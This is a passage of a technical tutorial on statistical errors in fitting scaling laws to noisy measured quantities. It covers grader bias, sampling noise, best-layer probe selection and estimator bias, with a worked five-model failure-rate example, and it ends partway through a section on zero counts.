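# Statistical pitfalls in fitting scaling laws to noisy estimated quantities

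## What a scaling law fit assumes about its data

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates a measured quantity to an AI model's size, the amount of its training data or the computing power used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe the loss of language models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text and falls smoothly as models grow. Researchers have since fitted the same kind of curve to benchmark scores, the rate at which models fail a safety test, and the length of task a model can finish.

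Most of these quantities are estimates, computed from a finite number of test items, with an imperfect procedure, on one or a few trained copies of each model. Errors in these estimates can bend or tilt the fitted curve, or produce a trend where none exists. How much they distort the fit depends on what the fitting method assumes.

### Power laws and straight lines

In its simplest form a power law is

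y = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the size of the model, usually its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), y is the quantity of interest, A sets the overall level and α is the exponent. Doubling N multiplies y by 2^(−α) whatever the starting size, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^(−α). With α = 0.25, each doubling reduces y by about 16%.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A − α·log N, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. A power law therefore looks straight on log-log axes, where equal steps along an axis multiply the value by a fixed factor. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), a monograph on such regularities in economics, linguistics and biology, credits plots on logarithmic paper with the discovery of many of them, including Pareto's law of incomes. It also warns that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, so the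 rule of thumb is that a line should hold over more than two orders of magnitude before it is called a power law.

To find the exponent, the usual method is least squares. Write X for log N and Y for log y, with a bar for the average over all models. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, and the answer has a closed form:

slope = Σ(X − X̄)(Y − Ȳ) / Σ(X − X̄)²

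intercept = Ȳ − slope·X̄

The exponent α is the slope with its sign reversed. Points farther from the average log size have more influence on the slope, so the smallest and largest models largely determine it.

The other standard form, which DeepMind researchers introduced for language models in 2022 and which goes by the name of their model Chinchilla, adds a floor and a term for data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

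L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) explain in *(Mis)Fitting* that A/N^α is the error due to a limited number of parameters and B/D^β is the error due to limited data. E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

When D is fixed, the loss does not follow a straight line on log-log axes because it has a floor, F, made up of every term except A/N^α. The slope is −α·(L − F)/L, so at a size where half the loss is floor, the curve falls only half as steeply as α would suggest. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a fit that omits the irreducible error can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. The excess L − F does follow a straight line, but only over a middle range, which Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*,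 place between an early plateau, where a model does no better than a best guess, and the final approach to the floor. Because E is not known in advance, the fit has no closed-form solution, and software has to search for all five constants together. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that sets of constants that fit the data almost equally well can give very different forecasts.

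A large model is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so developers train small models of different sizes, fit a scaling law to the results and extrapolate. They use the law to predict the loss of a planned model, divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and data, compare architectures, and set the learning rate and batch size. Safety researchers have begun to fit scaling laws for monitoring tools too. The evidence behind a fit is often thin. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, and those that gave the number of points behind each law reported from 4 to several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. A majority of the 51 papers reported no meaningful check of the law they had fitted.

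### The measured value and the true one

A simple bookkeeping equation keeps the possible errors apart:

measured value = true value at that size + training variation + estimator bias + sampling noise

The true value is the average score that models of that size and recipe would get with a flawless procedure and an unlimited test. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) uses a similar equation. Its "ideal loss" is the loss over all text of the relevant kind, averaged over training runs. The equation includes error from the finite test set and from differences between runs. It has no term for bias, which is reasonable for loss but much less so for other quantities.

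Training variation is the difference between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The seed is the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Measuring this variation requires training the same model repeatedly, as van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) did in *PolyPythias*, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Few groups have enough compute to do this for large models. A substitute that needs less compute is the scatter among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training or at release. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty versions of a one-billion-parameter model, varying either the starting parameters or the data order. They found that the scatter between seeds correlated closely, across benchmarks, with the scatter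 among the last few checkpoints of a single run.

Estimator bias is the difference between the average value a procedure gives and the true value. If an automatic grader overlooks one failure in ten, measured failure rates will be 10% too low on average, and adding test items or seeds won't reduce this bias.

Sampling noise comes from testing on a finite set of items. If a model fails a proportion p of all possible items and a tester draws n of them at random, the measured failure rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(p(1−p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions, where a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Wang divides this noise into the part that comes from which questions are on the test and the part that comes from the model answering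 the same question differently on different tries. Asking each question many times reduces only the second part, so a score that barely changes between reruns can still be off by several points.

### Four assumptions

Ordinary least squares on logarithms takes four things for granted:

1. The sizes on the horizontal axis are exact.
2. The measurements are right on average.
3. The noise in log y has the same spread at every size, and the errors of different models are unrelated.
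4. The true relationship is the curve being fitted.

Even a model's size depends on a convention, because parameters can be counted with or without the output layer. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, the smallest model has 5.2 million parameters with the output layer and 0.33 million without it, while the largest has 902 million with it and 826 million without. Including the layer therefore increases the smallest model's count by a factor of nearly 16 and the largest's by 9%.

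Equal noise in log y means that a typical error is the same percentage of the true value at every size. Li and colleagues advise against taking logs before fitting, because doing so exaggerates errors at small values. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Allometry of Coarse Root Biomass*, which used 159 excavated trees to relate root weight to trunk diameter. Regression on logs gave an exponent of 2.38, and a direct fit to the raw weights gave 1.59. For 107 Malaysian trees of known root weight, the log fit predicted the total to within 9%, while the direct fit was 48% too low. Logs suited the trees because their root weights scattered by a roughly constant percentage. Whether to follow Li and colleagues' advice therefore depends on how the noise changes with size. Neither method suits a failure rate, because its absolute error shrinks as the rate falls while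 its percentage error grows. A model with no observed failures also can't be included in a log fit, because zero has no logarithm. The usual practice, according to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, is to ignore such points.

Errors are also less often independent than they seem. If every model is tested on the same questions, an unusually hard set raises all the failure rates together. Checkpoints from one training run share that run's random variation.

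Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted the Chinchilla form to models of up to about one billion parameters and then predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on various amounts of data. The typical error was 0.0174, compared with 0.0056 for a form that lets model size and data interact. The Chinchilla form's misfit was visible in its residuals (the gaps between points and curve), which rose with more data for small models and fell for large ones.

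A high R², the share of the variation in the points that a line accounts for, cannot replace that check. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) points out that data that follow no power law can still produce a high R². A small standard error is not enough either. In *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, straight-line fits to the sizes of 3,052 Brazilian cities give an exponent of 0.91 with a standard error of 0.001 and an R² above 0.99. Other standard methods give exponents between 1.00 and 1.19 for the same cities.

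### Why loss is easier than a probe score or a failure rate

Pretraining loss on a large test set nearly meets the assumptions about measurement. The average loss over randomly chosen text is an unbiased estimate of the average over all such text, and the noise is tiny. Ajroldi and colleagues trained five copies of a 50-million-parameter model, identical except for the seed, and tested them on 204,800 sequences. The losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027. Sampling accounted for only 0.00063, and because variances add, nearly all the variation came from training. Their fitted law gives a loss of about 3.1 for such a model, so the noise is below 0.1% of the loss. The noise is not quite equal at all losses. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* uses a working estimate of seed noise that, on one of its two datasets, falls from 0.05 at losses above 7 to 0.002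 at losses below 3. Even the larger figure is under 1% of the loss.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A safety probe, for example, might use them to detect harmful requests. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses 1 − AUROC, an error that can fall along a power law. But a probe trained on too few labelled examples scores near chance no matter how much information the activations contain. Its score is then a biased measure of that information, and a larger test set does not remove the bias.

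Benchmark accuracy can also be noisy. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of training a one-billion-parameter model. They recommend measures closer to loss where these are available. Rare failures often have no such alternative, and the whole estimate depends on a few events.

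### The five-model example

An invented data set shows how large these errors can be. Five models have 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters, and their true failure rate on a safety test is 0.16·N^(−0.25), where N is the number of parameters in billions. A tester gives each model 400 items. The goal is to forecast the failure rate of a sixth model, 16 times the size of the fifth.

| Parameters (billions) | True failure rate | Expected failures in 400 items |
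|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 45 |
| 16 | 0.080 | 32 |
| 64 | 0.057 | 23 |
| 256 | 0.040 | 16 |
| 4,096 (forecast target) | 0.020 | 8 |

In the base case there is no training variation and no estimator bias, only sampling noise. Because each model is four times the size of the one before, the least-squares formula shrinks to

α = [2·ln(y₁/y₅) + ln(y₂/y₄)] / (10·ln 4)

where y₁ to y₅ are the five rates in order of size. The true rates give 0.25, as they should. The middle model drops out entirely.

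If the largest model fails 12 items instead of the expected 16, and the other four models fail at exactly their true rates, the fitted exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.29. A deviation of this size is common, because the standard error of the count is about 4. Sampling noise is about 24% of the true rate for the largest model and 11% for the smallest. For the loss in the OpenEuroLLM runs, it is less than 0.1%.

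Researchers don't know the true rates in practice, so they have to judge from the data how far chance could have moved the exponent. A common tool is the bootstrap, which draws a new data set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and refits the law. It does this many times, and the spread of the refitted exponents indicates the uncertainty. Ajroldi and colleagues redrew their training runs 1,000 times and estimated the model-size exponent of their Chinchilla fit at 0.28, with a standard error of 0.05. Redrawing the test items captures only sampling noise, while redrawing whole models also captures training variation. Neither method reveals bias, because any bias in the original data is also present in every redrawn data set.

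Researchers usually report the uncertainty as an interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range for a fitted parameter or for the curve itself, computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, provided the assumptions hold. A prediction interval is a range for a new observation, and it is wider because the new observation has its own noise. For example, if we knew the true curve exactly, the confidence interval would have zero width, but we still could not say exactly how many of 400 items the sixth model would fail. The expected number is 8, but anything from 3 to 14 would be unremarkable, which is a measured failure rate of 0.0075 to 0.035.

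## Measurement bias that changes with model size

A biased procedure does not always spoil a scaling law. The exponent survives if the bias is the same percentage of the true value at every model size, and it moves if that percentage changes. Suppose a procedure returns, on average,

m(N) = c(N)·A·N^(−α)

where A·N^(−α) is the true value and c(N) is the factor by which the procedure distorts it at size N. Taking logarithms gives

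log m(N) = log A + log c(N) − α·log N

A grader that overlooks one failure in ten at every size has c = 0.9, which moves the whole line down without changing its slope. If instead the factor is itself a power of size, c(N) = c₀·N^δ, the equation becomes

log m(N) = log(A·c₀) − (α − δ)·log N

The points still lie on a straight line, so the residuals look fine, but the fitted exponent is α − δ. In the five-model example, where the sizes span a factor of 256, a distortion that grows steadily from a factor of one to a factor of two has δ = log 2 / log 256 = 0.125. That halves the exponent, from 0.25 to 0.125. For a distortion of any other shape, the fitted exponent is α minus the slope of a least-squares line through log c(N) against log N.

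### Floors and ceilings

A bias that adds a fixed amount to every measurement causes a larger percentage error as the true value falls. Suppose the grader in the five-model example wrongly flags some safe answers, which adds 0.02 to every measured failure rate.

| Parameters (billions) | True rate | Measured rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.180 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.133 | 18% |
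| 16 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 25% |
| 64 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 35% |
| 256 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 50% |
| 4,096 (forecast target) | 0.020 | 0.040 | 100% |

The fitted exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Extrapolating the line to the sixth model gives a rate of 0.034, which is 70% above the true rate but below the 0.040 that the same grader would report. The five measured rates bend away from the line by at most about 2%, which is too little to see because the sampling noise is far larger.

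Real graders also miss some failures. Let q₁ be the chance that the grader flags a real failure and q₀ the chance that it passes a safe answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classical relationship between the measured rate m and the true rate y:

m = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)·y + (1 − q₀)

The first term only rescales the true rate, which doesn't change the exponent. The second term is a floor that depends only on false alarms. Missed failures therefore distort a scaling law much less than false alarms do, although a safety tester would usually worry more about missed failures.

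False alarms can be very common. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses an ensemble of automatic graders to test whether adversarial prompts can get models to produce harmful answers. The ensemble passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, which was the best balance among the candidates tested. With those error rates, the true rates of 0.160 down to 0.040 in the five-model example would be measured as 0.452 down to 0.397, and the exponent would be 0.02. This is a harsh illustration because answers to adversarial prompts are unusually hard to grade. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference to absorb part of the error, and according to the paper, its absolute rates should not be read as precise.

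Solving the equation for y gives a correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

y = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set of answers with known labels. These estimates have their own error: if people check 400 safe answers to estimate a false-alarm rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.007. An error of that size would change the exponent in the five-model example to 0.23 or 0.28, depending on its direction. The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is poor, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the denominator is then small. With the MLCommons error rates, the denominator is 0.457. Sampling noise alone would then give the corrected rate for the largest of the five models a standard error of about 0.05, more than the true rate of 0.04.

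A single calibration set works for all models only if the grader makes the same errors on all of them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects evidence that graders often don't. In one study, both graders frequently mistook a particular safe behaviour of the model Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In another, measured attack success fell as the models' answers got longer, plausibly because grading errors depend on length. Larger models may well write longer or more complicated answers than small ones. A tester would then need human labels for models of several sizes, especially the largest, where failures are rarest and the floor matters most.

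Guessing also creates a floor, but its effect depends on whether the fit uses accuracy or error rate. On four-option questions, a model that knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest scores 0.25 + 0.75·s. If s rises fourfold, from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy rises only 1.7-fold, from 0.325 to 0.55. The error rate is 0.75·(1 − s), a constant multiple of the share the model doesn't know, so guessing doesn't change its exponent.

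Wrong answer keys limit how low a measured error rate can go. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets. Subtracting such a floor, or treating all the errors that remain at the top of a benchmark as label noise, can hide real model failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of fifteen "saturated" benchmarks so that a perfect score was possible, and found that models still made genuine mistakes. Fitting a constant along with the power law does not solve this problem, because the fit can't distinguish a floor caused by the grader or answer key from a failure rate that really does level off.

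Scores near a metric's maximum can hide improvement with model size. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how well internal activity separates famous people and places from invented ones in four Polish language models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 at every size, so the test could not show whether larger models separated them better. Over the same range of sizes, the number of famous athletes about whom the models answered fully correctly rose from 0 to 19 out of 42. A harder test would leave room for improvement, but its scores would not be on the same scale as the old ones.

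### Folding around chance

Some probe studies, including *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), report |AUROC − 0.5|, the distance of AUROC from 0.5 in either direction, because a probe that consistently ranks items backwards is as informative as one that ranks them correctly. But taking the absolute value makes chance errors in both directions look like signal.

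For a probe with no information, tested on n₁ positive and n₀ negative items, the standard error of AUROC is

σ = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀))

With 200 items of each kind and no signal, the score averages exactly 0.5, with a standard deviation σ of 0.029. The folded score, which is the absolute difference between the score and 0.5, averages σ·√(2/π), or 0.023.

If every model is tested on the same number of items, this is a floor of the same height for all of them and doesn't create a trend by itself. But it flattens a real trend, because folding inflates weak signals and barely changes strong ones. The folded score is on average 79% too high when the true distance is half a standard error, but less than 1% too high when it is two standard errors. If the true distance quadruples from the first value to the second as models grow 16-fold, the true exponent is 0.5. The average folded score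 grows only 2.25-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.29.

The remedy is to choose the probe's direction on separate data and report AUROC − 0.5 with its sign, so that chance errors cancel on average. Some of the signed values will be negative, though, and can't be shown on a log-log plot, so a researcher has to fit the curve on the original scale or use more test items. Signed scores can also mislead when the test items differ in kind from the data used to choose the direction, because a real signal can reverse between the two and score below chance.

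### The best of many layers

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and nobody knows in advance which layer holds the information a probe is meant to detect. Researchers therefore often train a probe on every layer and report the best score. Larger models usually have more layers, so there are more chances of a high score.

In the same null case, with 200 positive and 200 negative items and no signal in any layer, the highest AUROC would exceed 0.5 by 0.053 on average with 18 layers and by 0.070 with 80 if the layers' errors were independent. Folding raises these figures to about 0.06 and 0.08 because it also counts deviations below 0.5. If the 80-layer model has 256 times as many parameters, the result is an upward power law with an exponent of about 0.04, produced entirely by noise. The level is more misleading than the slope here. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (discussed below)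 show that, under a standard condition on the noise, the inflation grows no faster than √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, which is very slow.

The layers' errors are also correlated, because each layer adds to the output of the one before and all the probes are scored on the same test items, so an unlucky draw of items affects every layer. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the unfolded inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the figures of 0.053 and 0.070 become 0.024 and 0.031, and the difference between the two models is less than 0.01.

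A strong signal reduces the problem further, because a few layers are then clearly better than the others and the maximum comes from one of those few. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the score is close to 1 at every depth and the choice of layer hardly matters. Larger models also do not always have more layers. Among Brzezinka's models, the one with 4.5 billion parameters has 60 layers and the one with 11 billion has 50.

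The size of this inflation varies widely in practice. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed six models of brain recordings on three datasets. They compared the best layer on the test data with the layer that looked best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, and in 9 of 36 comparisons it changed whether an inner layer beat the output layer. Not all of this increase is chance inflation, because validation can pick the wrong layer when the validation and test recordings come from different people.

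Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a much smaller effect. They probed 16 language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for knowledge of spelling, and chose each layer using data separate from the scoring data. Picking the layer with the best score instead would have added only 0.001 to 0.019 to accuracy, and the gain did not tend to be larger in deeper models. One likely reason is that they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models did not have more layers to choose from. This method is easy to copy, although a coarse grid may miss a narrow peak in a deep model.

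Held-out selection removes the optimistic bias from the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the best layer is selected. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the selection on 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. The most frequently selected layer was chosen only 16 times, and the layer before it 13 times. When layers are this close, choosing the wrong one lowers the score only slightly. With few items and a narrow peak in the score across layers, it can lower the score more, and the reported score then understates what the model contains. Holding out data also leaves fewer items for training and testing the probe.

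A permutation baseline measures how high the score would go by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the entire analysis many times, including the search for the best layer. Brzezinka ran this baseline on all four model sizes, with 42 famous and 42 invented names. In the top 5% of shuffles, the best layer reached an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.74. A single layer chosen in advance would have needed only about 0.60 to stand out to the same degree. The observed scores of 0.95 and above are well above both levels, but without the baseline, a score of 0.68 would have looked like a finding.

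*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports the largest effect of this bias on a published scaling claim. The hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that neural networks represent the world in more similar ways as they grow, even when one learns from images and another from text. Part of the evidence came from CKA (centered kernel alignment), a similarity score that compares two models' activations on matched inputs. Researchers computed CKA for every pair of layers, which is 1,600 pairs for two 40-layer models, and kept the highest score.

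CKA is also biased by model width. Even when two d-dimensional representations are unrelated, a finite sample of n inputs produces chance correlations between them, and the average score is roughly proportional to d/n. Wider models therefore look more alike at any fixed n. The study used 1,024 image–caption pairs and models for which d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

To calibrate the score, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, using the same shuffle for every layer, and recomputed the maximum each time. With τ as the 95th percentile of these shuffled maxima and T as the observed maximum, the calibrated score is

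(T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ

Shuffling one layer pair at a time and taking the maximum afterwards did not remove the inflation. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after it. With a different measure, which compares only the nearest neighbours of each input in the two models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The chance level of this measure depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on width. The evidence for convergence in overall geometry was therefore largely an artefact of width and depth, but the evidence for shared neighbours remained after calibration.

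A permutation baseline measures how much selection inflates a score when there is no signal. Selection inflates a strong signal less than it inflates pure noise, so subtracting the shuffled maximum can overcorrect. The calibrated score above also stretches the scale by a different amount for each model, because τ differs, so an exponent fitted to it is not the exponent of the underlying similarity. It is safer to use the baseline to decide which models show any signal, and to fit the curve to scores from held-out layers.

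Shuffling also can't expose a real but irrelevant difference between the two classes. In Brzezinka's data, the number of tokens in an athlete's name alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 under the two smaller models' tokenizer and 0.61 under the two larger models' tokenizer. A probe could pick up this clue, whose strength changes with model size. Acharya and colleagues guarded against such shortcuts by subtracting the accuracy of predictors that used only simple features of the word, such as its length. Jeon and colleagues probed an untrained copy of each network, which shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the input. Both controls work only for the shortcuts they include.

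### Quantities inside the network

Researchers also fit trends to properties of the activations or weights, such as their entropy or dimension. Estimating these often requires more data as the network grows, but researchers tend to use the same amount for every model.

Entropy is the simplest case. Suppose a layer can be in any of K states, with probabilities p₁ to p_K, and its entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ. The plug-in estimate replaces each pᵢ with the observed share p̂ᵢ among n inputs. Each share is right on average, but the function −p·ln p curves downward, so chance errors in p̂ᵢ lower the result on average. Its second derivative is −1/p and the variance of p̂ᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The second-order term of a Taylor expansion is therefore

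½ · (−1/pᵢ) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n = −(1 − pᵢ)/(2n)

Summing over all K states gives a bias of about −(K − 1)/(2n).

A layer of D on–off neurons has K = 2^D states, so each extra neuron doubles the bias. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, simulated such layers with 1,000 samples. The true entropy rises in proportion to D, but the estimate began to fall below it at seven or eight neurons and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits. The estimate cannot go higher because by then every sample shows a different state. If each neuron is an independent coin flip, going from 10 neurons to 20 doubles the true entropy from 10 bits to 20, but the estimate rises only from about 9.2 bits to just under 10, which gives an exponent of 0.12 instead of 1.

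The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a researcher can cancel its leading term by estimating the entropy with n inputs and again with n/2, then subtracting the second estimate from twice the first. This extrapolation works only while n is large compared with K. For the 20-neuron layer, the estimates with 1,000 and 500 inputs are about 10 and 9 bits, so extrapolation gives 11 bits, but the true entropy is 20.

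Estimates of mutual information, which measures how much a layer reveals about the input, have long been disputed for related reasons. Researchers estimated it by sorting continuous activations into bins, and reported that networks first gain and then lose information during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that in the deterministic networks these researchers used, the changes had to be estimation errors. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) repeated the experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got very different results. In one network, using 30 bins violated the theorem that a later layer cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one. These trends were over training time, not model size, but using a fixed number of bins would be just as risky when comparing models of different sizes.

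The participation ratio is a common measure of how many dimensions a set of activations occupies. If λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions, it equals (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is D when D directions share the variance equally. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximation for its bias with P inputs and Q sampled neurons:

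1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

In an artificial network the researcher can read every neuron, so the 1/Q term drops out and only the number of inputs matters. Suppose the true dimension doubles with each successive model, rising from 50 to 800 across the five, for a true exponent of 0.5. With 500 inputs, the estimates run from 45 to 308 and the fitted exponent is 0.35.

The formula also suggests a correction. Plotting 1/estimate against 1/P for several values of P should give a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/(true value). For the largest model, the estimate is 190 with 250 inputs and 308 with 500, and the line through these two points gives the true value of 800. Chun and colleagues correct the estimator itself by leaving out the products in which an input or neuron is paired with itself. On synthetic data, their estimator recovered the known answer of 50, apart from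 a small remaining bias in very small samples. The extrapolation is less reliable because it assumes that all inputs produce activations of similar size.

Similarity scores inherit these biases. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a version of CKA that corrects only for the number of inputs can be close to zero for two perfectly aligned representations if their dimension far exceeds the number of neurons sampled. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) found that the bias of another similarity measure also varied with dimension. If dimension grows with model size, either bias can be mistaken for a scaling trend.

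More data may not help with estimating intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the activations lie. The usual estimators compare the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that these estimators underestimate high dimensions, and that the error grows with the dimension. It also proves that in almost all standard networks the true value cannot rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates regularly rise in the early layers. For language models the true value is zero, because a finite vocabulary produces only separate points. The estimates still follow a consistent pattern, which the paper links to how evenly the activations spread across directions, so a scaling law for "intrinsic dimension" would have to describe that spread.

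Estimates of the local learning coefficient depend on the settings of a sampling algorithm. The coefficient is roughly the number of directions in a model's parameter space that the training data constrain. To estimate it, researchers nudge the weights at random while pulling them back towards their trained values, then multiply the average rise in loss by a constant. If the nudges are too large, the weights leave the region around the trained values that the coefficient describes.

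Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found this in Pythia-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters. Standard settings moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent that made the estimate reflect only the pull.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated the coefficient for Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and had to reduce the sampler's step size from 10⁻³ for the smallest to 3×10⁻⁶ for the largest. It also halved the number of steps from one billion parameters upward. This tuning may be necessary, but a trend across these models mixes the effects of size and settings. Repeating the estimates for each model with several step sizes and run lengths would show how much the settings matter.

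Calibration on models with a known answer is the strongest check available. For deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, theory gives the coefficient exactly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) reported accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, used deep linear networks to compare five samplers and found that one which adapts its step size to each parameter did best. They note that no existing theory guarantees the samplers converge in networks like these. Accuracy on linear networks is encouraging but may not carry over to transformers, which have different loss surfaces. The largest Pythia model in the scaling comparison also has 69 times as many parameters as the largest network with a known answer.

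## Noise that changes with model size

A measurement can be right on average at every model size and still be noisier at some sizes than at others. Statisticians call this unequal noise heteroscedasticity. Failure rates almost always have it, because the safest models produce the fewest failures to count.

Unequal noise makes ordinary least squares less precise than it could be and makes the usual error bars wrong, but it does not by itself bias the fitted slope. The slope becomes biased when a researcher takes logarithms of the noisy values, because the logarithm introduces a bias that grows with the noise.

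### Precision and error bars

Suppose the log measurements follow Y = log A − αX + ε, where the noise ε averages zero at every size but has a variance v that depends on size. Putting this into the least-squares formula gives

error in the slope = Σ(X − X̄)ε / S, where S = Σ(X − X̄)²

Every ε averages zero, so the error in the slope does too, whatever the variances are. If the models' errors are independent, the variance of the slope is

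Σ(X − X̄)²·v / S²

Statistical software usually reports s²/S instead, where s² is a single noise variance estimated from the residuals. The two expressions agree when v is the same at every model size. s²/S tends to be too small when the noisiest models are at the ends of the size range, and too large when they are in the middle.

For a failure rate, let p be the true rate and p̂ the rate measured on n items. A small error in p̂ changes the logarithm by about (p̂ − p)/p. Dividing the standard error of p̂ by p therefore gives

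standard deviation of ln p̂ ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

In the five-model example, this more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest.

| Parameters (billions) | True rate | Standard deviation of ln p̂, 400 items | Expected failures, 50 items | Chance of no failures, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.11 | 8.0 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.14 | 5.7 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.080 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 1.5% |
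| 64 | 0.057 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 5.4% |
| 256 | 0.040 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 13% |

With 400 items, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.041 for the fitted exponent, close to the true value of 0.043. The formula understates the forecast's error by more, because the forecast depends most on the largest fitted model, which is also the noisiest. The line's prediction for the log of the sixth model's rate has a true standard error of 0.29, but the formula gives 0.24. For predicting a new measurement of that model on 400 items, the true standard error is 0.45 and the formula gives 0.30. The usual prediction interval is therefore about a third too narrow, mainly because the formula assumes the sixth model is no noisier than the other five.

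### The bias from taking logarithms

The approximation above used only the first term of a Taylor expansion. The next term produces the bias:

ln p̂ ≈ ln p + (p̂ − p)/p − (p̂ − p)²/(2p²)

The middle term averages zero, but the last one does not. Its average is minus half the relative variance of p̂, so

average of ln p̂ ≈ ln p − (1 − p)/(2np)

As with the entropy estimates, the bias arises because the function curves downward. If the relative variance is the same at every size, as it roughly was for the excavated trees, the bias shifts only the intercept. For failure rates, the downward bias grows as models get safer, which makes the fitted exponent too high.

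With 400 items, the shortfall in the five-model example grows from 0.007 for the smallest model to 0.030 for the largest, and the average fitted exponent is 0.254 instead of 0.25. This bias of 0.004 is too small to notice next to a standard error of 0.043. Testing more models over the same range of sizes would shrink the standard error but not the bias, because reducing the bias requires more items per model.

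### Fifty items and zero counts

Suppose the tester can run only 50 items per model. The approximation now gives an average exponent of 0.28, but the exact average does not exist, because there is a 19% chance that at least one of the five models shows no failures, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The fitted exponent therefore depends on how the tester handles zeros.

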